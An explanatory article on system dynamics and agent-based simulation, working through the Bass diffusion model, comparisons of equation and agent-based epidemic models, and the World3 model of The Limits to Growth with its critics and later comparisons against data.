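# System dynamics and agent-based simulation models of AI futures

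## How system dynamics and agent-based simulations work

System dynamics and agent-based modelling are two methods of simulating, on a computer, systems whose parts affect one another over time. A system dynamics model tracks accumulated quantities, such as a country's machinery or the number of people who use a product, and calculates how fast each one increases and decreases. An agent-based model simulates many separate decision-makers, such as people, firms and governments, each following rules, and the overall outcome results from their interactions. Researchers have used both methods to study investment in computing, the spread of AI through firms, races between AI developers, and AI's relation to employment, inequality and regulation. A model's output follows from its assumptions, and only some modellers present theirs as a forecast.

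Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out system dynamics in his book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). He saw management as "the process of converting information into action", a phrase that *Reflections on System Dynamics in 2025* (Morecroft, 2025) puts at the centre of the field. His successors still focus on what decision-makers know and how late information reaches them. World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, came from the same tradition. Agent-based modelling has no single founder. Around 1970 the economist Thomas Schelling represented two groups of people on a board and let each person move whenever too few neighbours belonged to their own group. Sharply segregated districts formed even when everyone would have accepted a mixed one. In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, agents with different eyesight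 and appetites gather sugar on a grid, and a very unequal distribution of wealth develops. Epstein later argued that explaining a pattern requires generating it in this way.

### A technology spreading as a stock and a flow

Modellers have worked out the spread of a new technology both ways, which makes it a convenient first example. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the standard equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales data for eleven products. Suppose that a market holds N = 100 people, that all of them will adopt the technology sooner or later, and that each adopts only once. Write A for the number who have adopted so far. Then

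dA/dt = (p + qA/N)(N − A)

A is the stock, the quantity that accumulates, and dA/dt is the flow, the number of new adopters per year. N − A is the number of people who have yet to adopt, and the first bracket is the rate at which each of them adopts. In *The Bass Model*, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007) derive the equation from this rate, which is a constant p plus an amount that grows with the number of existing adopters. The constant p represents advertising and other outside influence, and q represents imitation and word of mouth. Averaged over past products, p is about 0.03 and q is about 0.38, with time measured in years.

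At launch nobody can spread the word, so the flow is 0.03 × 100 = 3 adopters a year. By the time ten people have adopted, the rate for each remaining person has more than doubled, to 0.068, and the flow has risen to 6.1 a year. Adopters tell other people about the technology, and some of those people adopt it and tell others. Modellers call this a reinforcing loop, a chain of causes that amplifies a change. A balancing loop, which counteracts change, also operates from the start, because every adoption leaves fewer people who could still adopt. When 80 people have the technology, each of the others is eleven times as likely to adopt as at launch, but only 20 of them are left, so the flow has fallen back to 6.7 a year.

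The flow of adopters peaks in between, after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. Here that is about 6.2 years, when about 46 people have already adopted and the flow is about 11 adopters a year. Plotted over time, A follows an S-shaped curve. If p exceeds q, the flow is highest at the start and falls from then on, a pattern that Lilien and colleagues associate with blockbuster films.

The averages may be misleading. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, pooled 213 applications from 15 articles and related the parameters to the type of innovation, the country, and how each researcher had specified and estimated the model. Nearly all products with a usable sales history succeeded, and Lilien and colleagues warn that parameters borrowed from them will predict success for any new product.

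To run the equation, a computer needs a starting value for A and a time step, Δt. It calculates the flow, multiplies it by Δt, adds the result to the stock, and repeats. Starting from zero, one-year steps give 3 adopters after the first year, 7.0 after the second and 27.3 after the fifth. The exact solution at five years is higher, at 33.1, because the computer holds the flow constant during each step, when word of mouth would keep increasing it. Quarter-year steps give 31.5, and modellers routinely shorten the step until the answer stops changing.

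With ten initial adopters, the peak comes after 3.9 years instead of 6.2, because the market starts further along the same curve. With no initial adopters and p = 0, no one ever adopts.

Bass's equation contains no delay, so people start recommending the product as soon as they adopt it. It also cannot overshoot. Morecroft retells a lesson that Mass and Senge wrote for MIT students in 1975 about rabbits in a closed field. If the population is the only stock, births and deaths depend on it alone. When the population climbs to the point where births equal deaths, it stops changing. Births and deaths then stop changing too, so nothing can push the population past that point and back down.

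A second stock makes overshoot possible. Mass and Senge's other example is a factory that hires people to rebuild its inventory, following a rule that Morecroft gives in general form:

corrective action = (desired level − apparent level) / time to correct the gap

When inventory reaches its target, the factory still has the extra workers it hired during the shortage, so goods keep piling up until managers lay people off. Whether inventory and staffing then settle or keep oscillating depends on the factory's hiring policy. Late reports make the problem worse because managers react to an inventory level that has already changed.

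### The same technology spreading among separate people

The agent-based version replaces the equation for A with a list of a hundred people, each with a list of contacts and a record of whether they have adopted. In each short time step, a person who has not yet adopted does so with probability (p + q × the share of their contacts who have adopted) × Δt. The computer draws a random number to decide each case, then counts the adopters. The S-shaped curve usually appears again, although no rule specifies it. Modellers call this emergence, meaning a property of the whole that comes from the interaction of the parts.

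How closely the agent-based curve matches the curve from Bass's equation depends on who is in contact with whom. Fibich, Golan and Schochet (2024) point out in *Monotone convergence of spreading processes on networks* that the equation implicitly assumes a network in which everyone is in contact with everyone else on equal terms. On such a network, the two curves converge as the population grows without limit, a result that *Compartmental limit of discrete Bass models on networks* (2022) credits to Niu. *Universal Bounds for Spreading on Networks* (2023) proves that in any finite population the average number of adopters stays below Bass's curve. In a population of one, for example, the person has nobody to imitate and has a 17% chance of having adopted after 6.2 years, when the equation gives 46%. In larger groups, the shortfall arises because one early adoption makes the next more likely,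 so adoption spreads quickly in some runs and slowly in others. The fast runs use up their non-adopters too soon to compensate for the slow ones.

The first thing the agents add is chance. With p = 0.03 and a hundred people, the first adoption takes four months on average, but in one run out of twenty it takes more than a year. The equation always gives 3.6 adopters after one year.

Clustering causes a larger error in the equation. Fibich and Gibori solved the model exactly for a very long ring, where each person has two contacts, one on either side. Two neighbouring non-adopters can hear word of mouth only from the people at either end of the pair. They have the same exposure to word of mouth as a single non-adopter but twice the exposure to advertising, so a non-adopter's neighbour has adopted with probability 1 − e^(−pt), which is 17% after 6.2 years. Most neighbours of non-adopters are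 therefore non-adopters too, and adopters' word of mouth goes largely to people who have already adopted. With the same p and q, total adoption on the ring at that date is 32%, against 46% in the equation.

Real markets seem to share this slow start, although they are neither rings nor perfectly mixed. In *Innovation Diffusion*, a review of the marketing literature, Muller and Peres report that real products often take longer to take off than Bass's equation predicts. They attribute the difference to the equation's assumptions that people start talking about a product at once and that this talk reaches everyone.

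People also differ in how readily they respond to advertising (p) and to their friends (q). The more responsive people tend to adopt first, and those who remain are on average harder to persuade, which often slows adoption. But Fibich and Golan (2021) showed in *Diffusion of new products with heterogeneous consumers* that when consumers differ in both p and q, this variety can also speed adoption up. A modeller therefore cannot correct the simple equation by always adjusting its answer in the same direction.

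### When the two versions agree

In 2002 two teams used different methods to model a smallpox attack and gave opposite advice. Kaplan, Craft and Wein used differential equations for a city of ten million and favoured vaccinating everybody. Halloran and colleagues simulated 2,000 individuals and favoured tracing and vaccinating contacts. Kaplan and Wein then put the other team's parameters into their own equations, came close to the other team's results, and concluded that the disagreement had come from the inputs, not the method.

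Rahmandad and Sterman (2008), in *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, set up a controlled comparison to separate the two kinds of disagreement. They studied an epidemic and left product adoption to later work, though the contagion loop is much the same. People move from susceptible to exposed to infectious to removed (recovered or dead). The exposed stage is a delay that averages 15 days. Because the equation puts all exposed people in a single stock, a person's chance of leaving it does not depend on how long they have been there, so some leave almost at once and others stay much longer. A chain of several stocks would give more realistic waiting times.

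Their agent-based version had 200 people, two of them exposed at the start, and used the same parameters as the equation. They tried five networks: everybody linked to everybody; random links; a "scale-free" network with a few highly connected hubs; a "small world" of mostly local links plus a few long ones; and a ring where people meet only their ten nearest neighbours. They ran each network a thousand times with identical people and a thousand times with people whose contact rates differed. The table gives the averages, with identical people before the slash and differing people after it.

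| Version | Day of peak | Share ill at peak | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | 48 | 27% | 98% |
| Everybody linked | 50 / 45 | 29% / 27% | 97% / 90% |
| Random | 53 / 50 | 27% / 25% | 92% / 86% |
| Scale-free | 61 / 44 | 25% / 24% | 92% / 80% |
| Small world | 87 / 84 | 18% / 17% | 92% / 83% |
| Ring | 84 / 75 | 9% / 9% | 65% / 51% |

The equation matches the agent runs better where people mix freely than where their contacts overlap. Differences between people bring the peak forward in every network, because the most sociable people catch the disease early and spread it. These differences also reduce the total number of infections, because the same people are the first to recover and stop spreading the disease. In Bass's market model, by contrast, adopters never stop spreading the word. In between 1.8% and 6.8% of the agent runs, the disease never reached a tenth of the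 population, because the first few people infected happened to recover before infecting many others. With these parameters, the equation always produces an epidemic.

To judge whether such gaps are large, Rahmandad and Sterman compare them with the scatter between runs, arguing that an official has to prepare for one outbreak, not the average of a thousand. In all ten conditions, the equation's peak day falls inside the range covering 95% of runs. Its share of people ill at the peak falls inside that range except on the small-world and ring networks, and its final toll does so in only three of the ten conditions. However, the more the runs vary, the easier it is for the equation's results to fall inside the range. On the ring with identical people, its toll of 98% counts as compatible with an average of 65%.

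Models with similar case curves can also support different policy decisions. In the scale-free network, a policy that cuts contacts as cases mount spares 75% of the population from infection if people are identical and 59% if they differ. A government whose costs fall between those two benefits should adopt the policy if people are identical but not if they differ. Refitting the equation does not solve this problem. The refitted equation matched the agents' case curves almost perfectly, but on the ring with differing people, its typical estimate was 1.35 new infections per early case, while the agents' parameters implied 4.1. This is an instance of the equifinality that makes calibrated models hard to test.

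The study's most useful finding for choosing a method may be the effect of reduced contact. When contacts fell in response to the outbreak, through quarantine or because frightened people stayed at home, the toll in the equation model dropped from 98% to 19%. No change of network reduced it nearly as much. Individual detail takes computing time and makes a model harder to understand, and a modeller who spends the whole budget on it may leave out a feedback loop that matters more.

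### Sampling, equilibrium and mixed models

Chance events occur within an agent-based run, whereas Monte Carlo sampling runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. If p lies between 0.01 and 0.03 and q between 0.3 and 0.5, Bass's equation puts the peak between 5.3 and 11 years after launch, and sampling shows how the dates spread across that interval. Sampling doesn't specify how this year's adopters lead to next year's, so the equation must. Sampling can also be used with formulas that don't involve time.

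Many studies need both kinds of model. When Rahmandad and Sterman raised the number of people each early case infects from 3 to 6, the estimated range for smallpox, the epidemic in their equation model peaked on day 36 instead of day 64. They judge that shift comparable to the effect of dropping the model's assumptions that people mix perfectly and are identical.

Equilibrium models, the usual tool of economics, instead look for a state in which supply meets demand and nobody would gain by acting differently. In Bass's market, setting the flow to zero gives a resting point of A = 100, whatever the value of q. That result is correct but omits the six-year climb to the peak. Many equilibrium models do trace a path through time, though they commonly assume that people plan well and foresee that path correctly.

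System dynamics modellers prefer to model decisions as rules of thumb. Morecroft justifies this by citing "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's term for the limits on what people can take in. Morecroft's example is a factory manager who watches distributors' orders and warehouse stock because the rest of the supply chain is too much to follow. Economists have long objected that a rule fitted to past behaviour may stop holding once a new policy gives people a reason to behave differently. The same objection applies to agent-based models whose rules are fixed in advance.

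Modellers often combine system dynamics with agent-based simulation. Pessoa, Naess and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution*, use both to simulate research projects in the oil and gas industry. Stocks and flows track the total work, including work sent back after failing review, while agents represent team members, tasks and controllers. The agents' progress changes the stocks, and the stocks in turn affect what the agents do next. The base case ran fifteen tasks in parallel over 156 weeks. In a separate scenario that varied team size, teams of four or five did best when tasks ran in parallel. This fits earlier findings that a slightly larger team helps but a much larger one spends its time communicating.

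## World3: the model behind The Limits to Growth and its first critics

World3 is a system dynamics model of the world's population and economy. It began with the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and civil servants who worried about problems no country could solve alone. Forrester attended one of its meetings in the summer of 1970. He sketched a model of the world on the flight home, according to *American Scientist* (2012), and had a working prototype a few weeks later. He published this model, now known as World2, in *World Dynamics* (1971). It had five stocks: population, capital, natural resources, pollution and the share of capital devoted to agriculture.

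A team of seventeen at MIT, led by Dennis Meadows and funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, then built the more detailed World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to general readers without the equations, which appeared two years later in a technical report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*.

### The five sectors

World3 treats the world as one place, with one average population, one general resource and one class of pollutant. About a hundred causal links connect them. The model has no national borders, trade or politics.

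The population sector has four age groups. WorldDynamics, a software version of the model, lists the equations, and the one for the youngest group is typical:

change in number of children per year = births − child deaths − children who grow into the next age group

Births depend on how many children families want and how well their birth control works. Families want fewer children as industrial output per person rises, but this adjustment can take a generation or two. Food, health services and pollution affect the death rate.

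Industrial capital means factories and machines. Part of what they produce each year goes to consumers, and the rest becomes service capital (such as schools and hospitals), agricultural capital (such as tractors and irrigation) or more industrial capital. Leaving aside labour shortages, the equation for output is

industrial output = industrial capital × (1 − f) / 3

The 3 means that it takes three dollars of capital to produce one dollar of output a year. Scarcity enters the model through f, the fraction of industrial capital that the world must use to obtain resources. While more than 60% of the original resource stock remains, f stays at 5%. It reaches 20% when 40% remains, and 50% when 30% remains.

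In World3, the share of capital needed to extract resources depends on how depleted they are. As the online encyclopedia EncycloReader points out, this makes the amount of capital needed depend on how much capital exists and not on how much of the resource people use. A world that used a quarter as much metal would still have to set aside the same share of its capital at the same stage of depletion. Better data would not fix this flaw, because it is in the model's structure.

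Resource use per person follows an S-shaped curve as industrial output per person rises. It climbs from the 1970 world average, at an output of about $230 per person, to seven times that level at the American output of $1,600, and then flattens. The modellers based the shape on steel and copper consumption.

World3's agricultural sector limits farmland to about 3.2 billion hectares, roughly half of which was under cultivation in 1970. Investment can raise yields to seven times their 1900 average, while erosion and growing cities take land away. When food runs short, capital moves from industry into farming.

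The pollution sector covers long-lived poisons such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. These cause harm after a delay, and the environment's capacity to absorb them can become saturated. In the model, pollution at ten times the 1970 level hardly shortens lives, but at a hundred times the 1970 level it shortens them greatly. Meadows and his team had very little data on this relationship. They tried several curves, found that the choice made no substantial difference to the model's overall behaviour, and kept what they considered a conservative guess.

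### The standard run

The standard run starts in 1900 and assumes that the relationships of the previous hundred years will continue. By 1970, population has risen from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion, roughly as it did in reality, and about 95% of the resource stock remains.

Capital grows because factories produce more factories. If consumers take 43% of industrial output, the model's standard value, and farming and services take 10% each, 37% is left for new industrial capital. With f at 5%, investment adds 11.7% to the capital stock each year. Machines last fourteen years on average, so 7.1% of the stock wears out each year, and capital grows by 4.6% a year.

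A larger and richer population then runs down the resource stock faster, and f rises. Output starts to fall first, because a growing share of the machines is used to extract resources. When f reaches about 42%, with roughly a third of the resource left, investment only just replaces worn-out machines, and after that capital shrinks too.

Farming and services decline with industry because they depend on it for fertiliser, energy and equipment. Population keeps growing for a while because many young people have yet to have children and families adjust slowly to new conditions. Food per person falls, health services deteriorate, and eventually deaths exceed births. Meadows and colleagues call this pattern overshoot and collapse. The system grows past a level it can sustain, then declines because warnings come late or the limit itself erodes.

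### Why doubling the resources does not prevent the collapse

The standard run assumes that in 1970 the world had enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. When the modellers doubled the stock, industry reached a higher peak and released more pollution than the environment could absorb. Deaths rose, food production fell, and even the doubled stock was severely depleted by the end of the run.

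Exponential growth explains why the second half of the stock goes so quickly. If a stock would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, it lasts

ln(rs + 1)/r years

If resource use grows 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts 60 years, and one that would last 500 years lasts 76. Growth in World3 isn't constant, but the same arithmetic applies to the model's early decades.

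Meadows and his team then added technologies, most of them starting in 1975. In the table below, "resource savings" means doubling the resource stock and cutting the new resources needed per unit of industrial output to one-quarter. "Pollution controls" cut pollution per unit of output to one-quarter, "higher yields" double what each hectare produces, and "birth control" means parents have only the children they want.

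| Technologies added | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Resource savings | Pollution |
| Resource savings, pollution controls | Food shortage |
| Resource savings, pollution controls, higher yields | Pollution |
| Resource savings, pollution controls, birth control | Food shortage, a decade or two later |
| All four | Land erosion, resource depletion and pollution together |

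Pollution returns in the fourth row because industrial output soon quadruples, which cancels the effect of the controls. In every run, a technology removes one limit and growth continues until it reaches another.

In the runs that avoid collapse, society deliberately stops growth. Holding population constant from 1975 isn't enough, because capital keeps growing and uses up resources. Holding capital constant as well prevents overshoot, but output still declines later as resources run down.

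The main stabilised run therefore combines limits on growth with new technology and different priorities. Births equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 industrial investment only replaces worn-out capital. Resource use and pollution per unit of output fall to a quarter of their 1970 values. People spend more on services and less on goods, invest in food for everyone even where this is unprofitable, protect the soil, and build machines that last longer. Average income settles at about $1,800, half the American average and three times the world average at the time, and life expectancy is nearly 70.

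Meadows and colleagues knew that no government could equate births and deaths overnight. Their more gradual scenario assumes that couples want two children on average and have perfect birth control, and it sets a target for industrial output per person near the 1975 level. Population ends up higher and living standards lower than if births and deaths were equated at once, but the system still stabilises. If the same policies start in 2000, food and resource shortages arrive before 2100. During the 25-year delay, the world uses as many resources as it would have used in 125 years under the earlier start.

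### What the authors predicted

A table in *The Limits to Growth* lists how long known mineral reserves would last if consumption kept growing at its current rate, giving nine years for gold and twenty for petroleum. A popular account of the book turns these figures into predictions that the world would run out of gold by 1981 and oil by 1992. The table's next column assumes five times the known reserves and gives 29 and 50 years. Meadows and colleagues added that actual availability would depend on ore grades, costs, new mining methods and substitution. World3 did not use these lifetimes; it modeled a single resource that started with a 250-year supply.

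The Limits to Growth also says that the runs themselves are not predictions. It leaves the vertical scales off its graphs and compares the exercise to throwing a ball. Anyone can say that the ball will rise and fall, but saying where it will land takes far more information. The modelers trusted each run only up to the point where growth ends, since they had no idea how societies would behave during a collapse.

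*The Limits to Growth* claimed that if the present system continued without major change, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", and that the most probable result would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline. This conditional forecast rests on the belief that the structure of the feedback loops matters far more than the numbers in them.

The World3 team defended publishing an unfinished model by arguing that politicians would otherwise rely on unwritten assumptions. Not everyone agreed that this made the model fit to guide policy. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), a critique published by the RAND Corporation, concluded that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated the case for their model.

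### Nordhaus on prices and data

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known attack in *World dynamics: Measurement without Data* (1973). His target was Forrester's World2, though much of what he wrote applied to World3 too. He complained that the model had no prices and no technical progress. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who sides firmly with Forrester, quotes Nordhaus's central charge in *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018): Forrester had drawn none of World2's 43 variables and 22 non-linear relationships from actual data or empirical studies.

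Nordhaus's main example was population. He plotted birth rates against national income for several countries and added a curve showing what Forrester's equation implied as consumption rose, but the curve didn't fit the data. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had held food, crowding and pollution constant in the equation, while all three had varied in the real countries. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell with income much as they did in the data.

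Nordhaus's graph therefore doesn't refute the population equations, but the reply doesn't confirm them either. When four influences change together, their errors can cancel, so a plausible total is weak evidence that each curve is right. In a model meant to explore conditions that have never occurred, each curve needs to be right, because the influences may no longer change together.

The charge that World3 had no data is also too strong. Its team compared countries' incomes with their birth rates and steel consumption, and their diets with life expectancy. Nordhaus (1992) softened his earlier charge, still objecting that nobody had estimated the 1972 model's behavioural equations statistically but allowing that the team seemed to have calibrated some of them, including the one for population. The pollution curve remains the clearest example of a relationship with almost no evidence behind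 it.

Two of his objections concern structure. The first is that Forrester's output equation gives implausible returns to scale, since doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields quadruples the output of pig iron. Bardi replies that the model's other equations correct this when they all run together. That doesn't answer the objection, because returns to scale describe what given inputs can produce, and the other equations can change only the inputs.

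World3's lack of prices matters more. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, switch to substitutes and mine poorer ores. Meadows and his colleagues knew this and had built a separate model of chromium that included costs, mining technology and substitution. In that model, chromium reserves that would last about 400 years at constant use lasted 125 years, by which time 60% of the original uses had switched to another material. Doubling the reserves added only twenty years. But World3 combines all resources into one, so it cannot represent a switch from one to another. Adding a price would not change that unless the modellers also divided the resource into several.

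### Steady technical progress

In *Models of Doom* (1973), Cole, Freeman, Jahoda and Pavitt of the University of Sussex examined both world models. They judged some of the data insufficient but, unlike Nordhaus, did not claim that the models had none. Their most important change was to let the technology for finding and recycling resources and for controlling pollution improve steadily each year. With this change, the collapse disappeared.

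Meadows and his team had also tried technologies, but each improvement happened only once. By the formula for resource lifetimes, a supply that would last 250 years at today's rate of use lasts 60 years if output grows by 4% a year. A one-time 75% cut in resource use per unit of output extends that to 93 years. If resource use per unit instead falls by 3% every year, total use grows by only 1% a year and the supply lasts 125 years. If it falls by 5% every year, total use shrinks, and all future use adds up to no more than 100 years' worth at today's rate, so the supply never runs out even though output keeps growing.

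So the collapse depends on a structural assumption about the form of technical progress. Whether progress can continue at the necessary pace is an empirical question. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) argued that technology is never free and that each further improvement tends to cost more than the last. At a sugar-beet plant, removing the first 30% of organic waste cost less than a dollar a pound, while at 95% each further pound cost $60. Costs like these make endless improvement of one process unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against replacing the process with another, which is how many large improvements come about.

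The Sussex runs therefore show that growth could continue if progress kept pace with it, but not that it will. Four years after the book appeared, Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* similarly argued that ultimate limits to economic growth certainly exist, but called the claim that strict physical limits are close "unproven and unprovable".

### Small changes in the parameters

Meadows and colleagues believed that World3's structure mattered more than its numbers. They wrote that even rather large changes in the input data would generally alter the timing of events but not the type of behaviour. Vermeulen and de Jongh challenged this in *Parameter Sensitivity of the "Limits to Growth" World Model* (1976), reporting that small changes to the parameters could remove the collapse.

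The capital equation shows how that can happen. In the example above, capital grew by 4.6% a year because investment added 11.7% and wear removed 7.1%. If production needs 10% more capital per unit of output, machines wear out 10% sooner, and consumers take a 10% larger share, growth falls to 1.5% a year. If all three parameters move 10% the other way, it rises to 8%. Few of the statistics available in 1972 could have estimated such quantities to within 10%.

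Comparing runs with history narrows the range of parameter values somewhat. A run with growth of 1.5% or 8% from 1900 onwards would not resemble the twentieth century, so the modellers could rule out many combinations without knowing each parameter exactly. This check does not apply to a change that begins in the 1970s, but such a change represents people starting to behave differently. If people consume more and invest less, they are moving towards the policy that Meadows and colleagues recommended. If that prevents the collapse, the result supports their advice but undermines their claim that only a major change in the system could do so.

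## World3 compared with fifty years of data

Critics in the 1970s could check World3 only against data from before 1970, which Meadows and his team had already used to calibrate it. Data from later decades offer a fairer test because the original model could not have been fitted to them. Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, knew of no study before his own that had compared the original runs with independent data.

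### Turner and the 1972 runs

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, took three runs from the book and set them against data for 1970 to 2000. They were the standard run (which later writers call "business as usual"), a run with technical improvements in every sector, and the stabilised run. He looked at how far each run was from the data in 2000, allowing a margin of 20% for the level of a variable and 50% for its rate of change. He also calculated an average error over the whole period:

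error = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

An error of 0.2 means that the typical gap is a fifth of the average observed value.

The table shows, in per cent, how far each run was above or below the data in 2000. It gives a range where Turner used two data series for one variable.

| Variable | Standard run | Technology run | Stabilised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0 | −25 |
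| Birth rate | +15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | +40 | −10 | 0 |
| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
| Services per person | −5 to +30 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Food per person | −5 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per person | +5 | +35 | +10 |
| Persistent pollution | +15 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run fits best overall, and its levels are mostly close to the data, but its rates of change are not. Four of the eight rates (those for death rate, resources, services and pollution) miss the 50% margin on at least one data series, so Turner was generous in concluding that nearly all the trends lay well within the uncertainty.

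The standard run got a perfect score for population because two errors cancelled out. Real birth and death rates were both lower than in the run. Turner argued that a good overall match counts in World3's favour, because a serious flaw in one part of the model would spread through its many links and cause visible errors elsewhere. That is reasonable up to a point, but the population figures are a counterexample.

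The poor fit of the other two runs is also weak evidence about World3, because both assume sweeping changes from 1975 that governments never made. Turner acknowledged that he was testing the scenarios as much as the model.

Six years later, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) extended the data to 2010 and again found that the standard run fitted best, though pollution had risen somewhat more slowly than in the run. The figures for industrial output stopped in 2007, just before the financial crisis, and Turner asked whether the crisis might be an early sign of the collapse in the standard run. But he accepted that the immediate cause was excessive debt, and World3 has no banks or debt.

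### Herrington's four scenarios

In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), the sustainability researcher Gaya Herrington used World3-03, the version that Meadows and colleagues published in 2004. It added two variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint (a measure of the land and water that people's consumption requires). Herrington compared ten variables with data available in 2019 and added a fourth scenario, which doubles the resources of the standard run and ends in a pollution crisis. In World3-03, the technology run leads to a moderate decline rather than a collapse.

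Herrington kept Turner's margins and counted how often each scenario came closest to the data, giving each tied scenario a point. The technology run scored seven, the doubled-resources run six, the standard run four and the stabilised run three. For two variables, no scenario was close enough to count. Herrington concluded that growth would probably halt within a decade or so, but could not determine from World3 whether a collapse would follow.

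These scores depend on very small differences. Most variables were within 20% of the data in all four scenarios, because the scenarios hardly diverge before 2020. The article is based on *Update to Limits to Growth*, a thesis Herrington wrote under the name Branderhorst (2020). Herrington had expected the standard run to fit best, and warned in the thesis that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

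The technology run scored best even though one of its main assumptions was failing, which is a reason to treat the scores with caution. The run assumes progress that would have cut pollution emissions to 10% below their 2000 level by 2020, but Herrington pointed out that carbon dioxide emissions had kept rising.

The study's figures for industrial output per person may be its most informative, since this is where the standard run turns down first. Over the last five years of data, output in the standard run had practically stopped growing. Its growth was a tenth of the real figure on one measure of real output, and slightly negative on the other, while real output rose. In the doubled-resources run, growth was about a third of the real figure on one measure and slightly above it on the other. This variable was therefore evidence against the standard run at the point where the scenarios began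 to differ.

### Nebel's recalibration

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues looked for the parameters that would bring World3-03 closest to the last fifty years of data, whereas Turner and Herrington did not change the model's parameters. They used eight data series, though the one for services covered only thirty years, and weighted each by how much they trusted it. Population had a weight of 1; food, welfare and the ecological footprint had 0.7 each; and the other four had 0.5 each.

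They chose 35 parameters for a computer program to adjust, starting from the values in the doubled-resources run. The program varied one parameter at a time between 50% and 150% of its starting value, in sixty steps, and ran the whole model at each step. It began each new round from the set of values with the lowest total error. It searched more finely around values it had already improved and widened the range when the best value lay at the edge of the range. The error fell steeply in the first twenty rounds and then levelled off.

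A search like this can get stuck at a point where no single change helps, although changing several parameters together would. Nebel and his colleagues repeated the search with different starting values and weights and found similar errors, but did not claim to have found the best possible fit.

The total error fell by 18% compared with the standard run, from 0.332 to 0.272. The gain was uneven:

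| Data series | Error in standard run | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Resources | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Some errors look huge because the team compared yearly percentage changes, not levels, for five of the series. An error of 1.11 for food means the typical gap between the modelled and observed growth rates was larger than the growth rate itself.

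The recalibrated run still overshoots and collapses. Food and population peak higher and a few years later than in the standard run. Industrial output also peaks higher, but slightly earlier. Pollution peaks about fifty years later. The fit for resources became worse, which matters because resource depletion still causes the collapse.

Three parameters changed most in relative terms. The first is the average lifetime of industrial capital, which the paper lists as rising from 2 years to 15.2, an increase of 662%. But the original World3 used 14 years. If machines lasted only two years, half would wear out every year, faster than the standard run's investment rates could replace them. The "2" is probably a mistake in the table or the software, and the real change is closer to 9%.

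The pollution transmission delay, the time between a pollutant's release and its harmful effects, rose from 20 years to 116, which is why pollution peaks so much later. Nebel and colleagues suspected that using carbon dioxide to represent all pollution might explain the shift.

The time needed to develop land for towns and industry fell from 10 years to about six months. None of the eight data series measures this directly, and six months is hard to believe as a world average. A fourth parameter, the share of working-age people in the labour force, came out at 1.02, which would mean more workers than people of working age. The program's values improved the fit, but some of them are impossible in the real world.

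### Why growth cannot test the collapse

Many versions of World3 fit the same history because the size of the resource stock makes no difference to output, food or population until the stock falls to 60% of its original size. In the equations, the stock affects the rest of the model only through f, the share of capital used to obtain resources, and f stays at 5% until that point.

If resource use grows by 4% a year from 1970, the standard stock reaches that point in about 2009 and a doubled stock in about 2024. These dates are rough because World3's growth rate is not constant. Until the first date, the model produces the same factories, harvests and population with either stock. Turner's first comparison stopped in 2000, so it could not have been used to distinguish the two cases.

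The recalibration ran into the same difficulty. The search ended 30% above the standard value when it started from the doubled stock, and slightly below the standard value when it started there. The final errors were nearly the same, another case of equifinality, so fifty years of data did not determine the quantity on which the date of the collapse most depends.

Nebel and his colleagues answered that every version they tried ended in overshoot and collapse. The pattern therefore does not depend on one exact set of parameters. But all the versions share the same equations, including the one that makes resources steeply more expensive once they run low. An error in that equation would affect every run in the same way.

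Turner made a similar defence after repeating Vermeulen and de Jongh's test of small parameter changes. In his runs, the changes delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and output per person stayed level for decades beforehand. He also argued that an oversensitive model could not have matched forty years of data. This argument is weaker because the data come from the period when large differences in the resource stock have no effect.

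The three studies compare World3's scenarios with one another, but not with a simple extension of pre-1970 trends. Population, food and industrial output grew fairly smoothly for most of the period, so such an extension might have fit the data nearly as well. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much the feedback loops contribute to World3's accuracy.

### Carbon dioxide and the unknown stock of resources

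No statistical office publishes figures for "persistent pollution" or "resources remaining", so each study used a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one in the model. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) recalibrated World3-03 to data for 1995 to 2012 in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, and warned that available data could not easily settle the values of these two quantities, which cause the collapses in the model.

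All three later comparisons measured pollution by carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which spreads worldwide, lasts a long time and has a reliable record. Turner wanted to include heavy metals and other poisons but found no suitable global data series.

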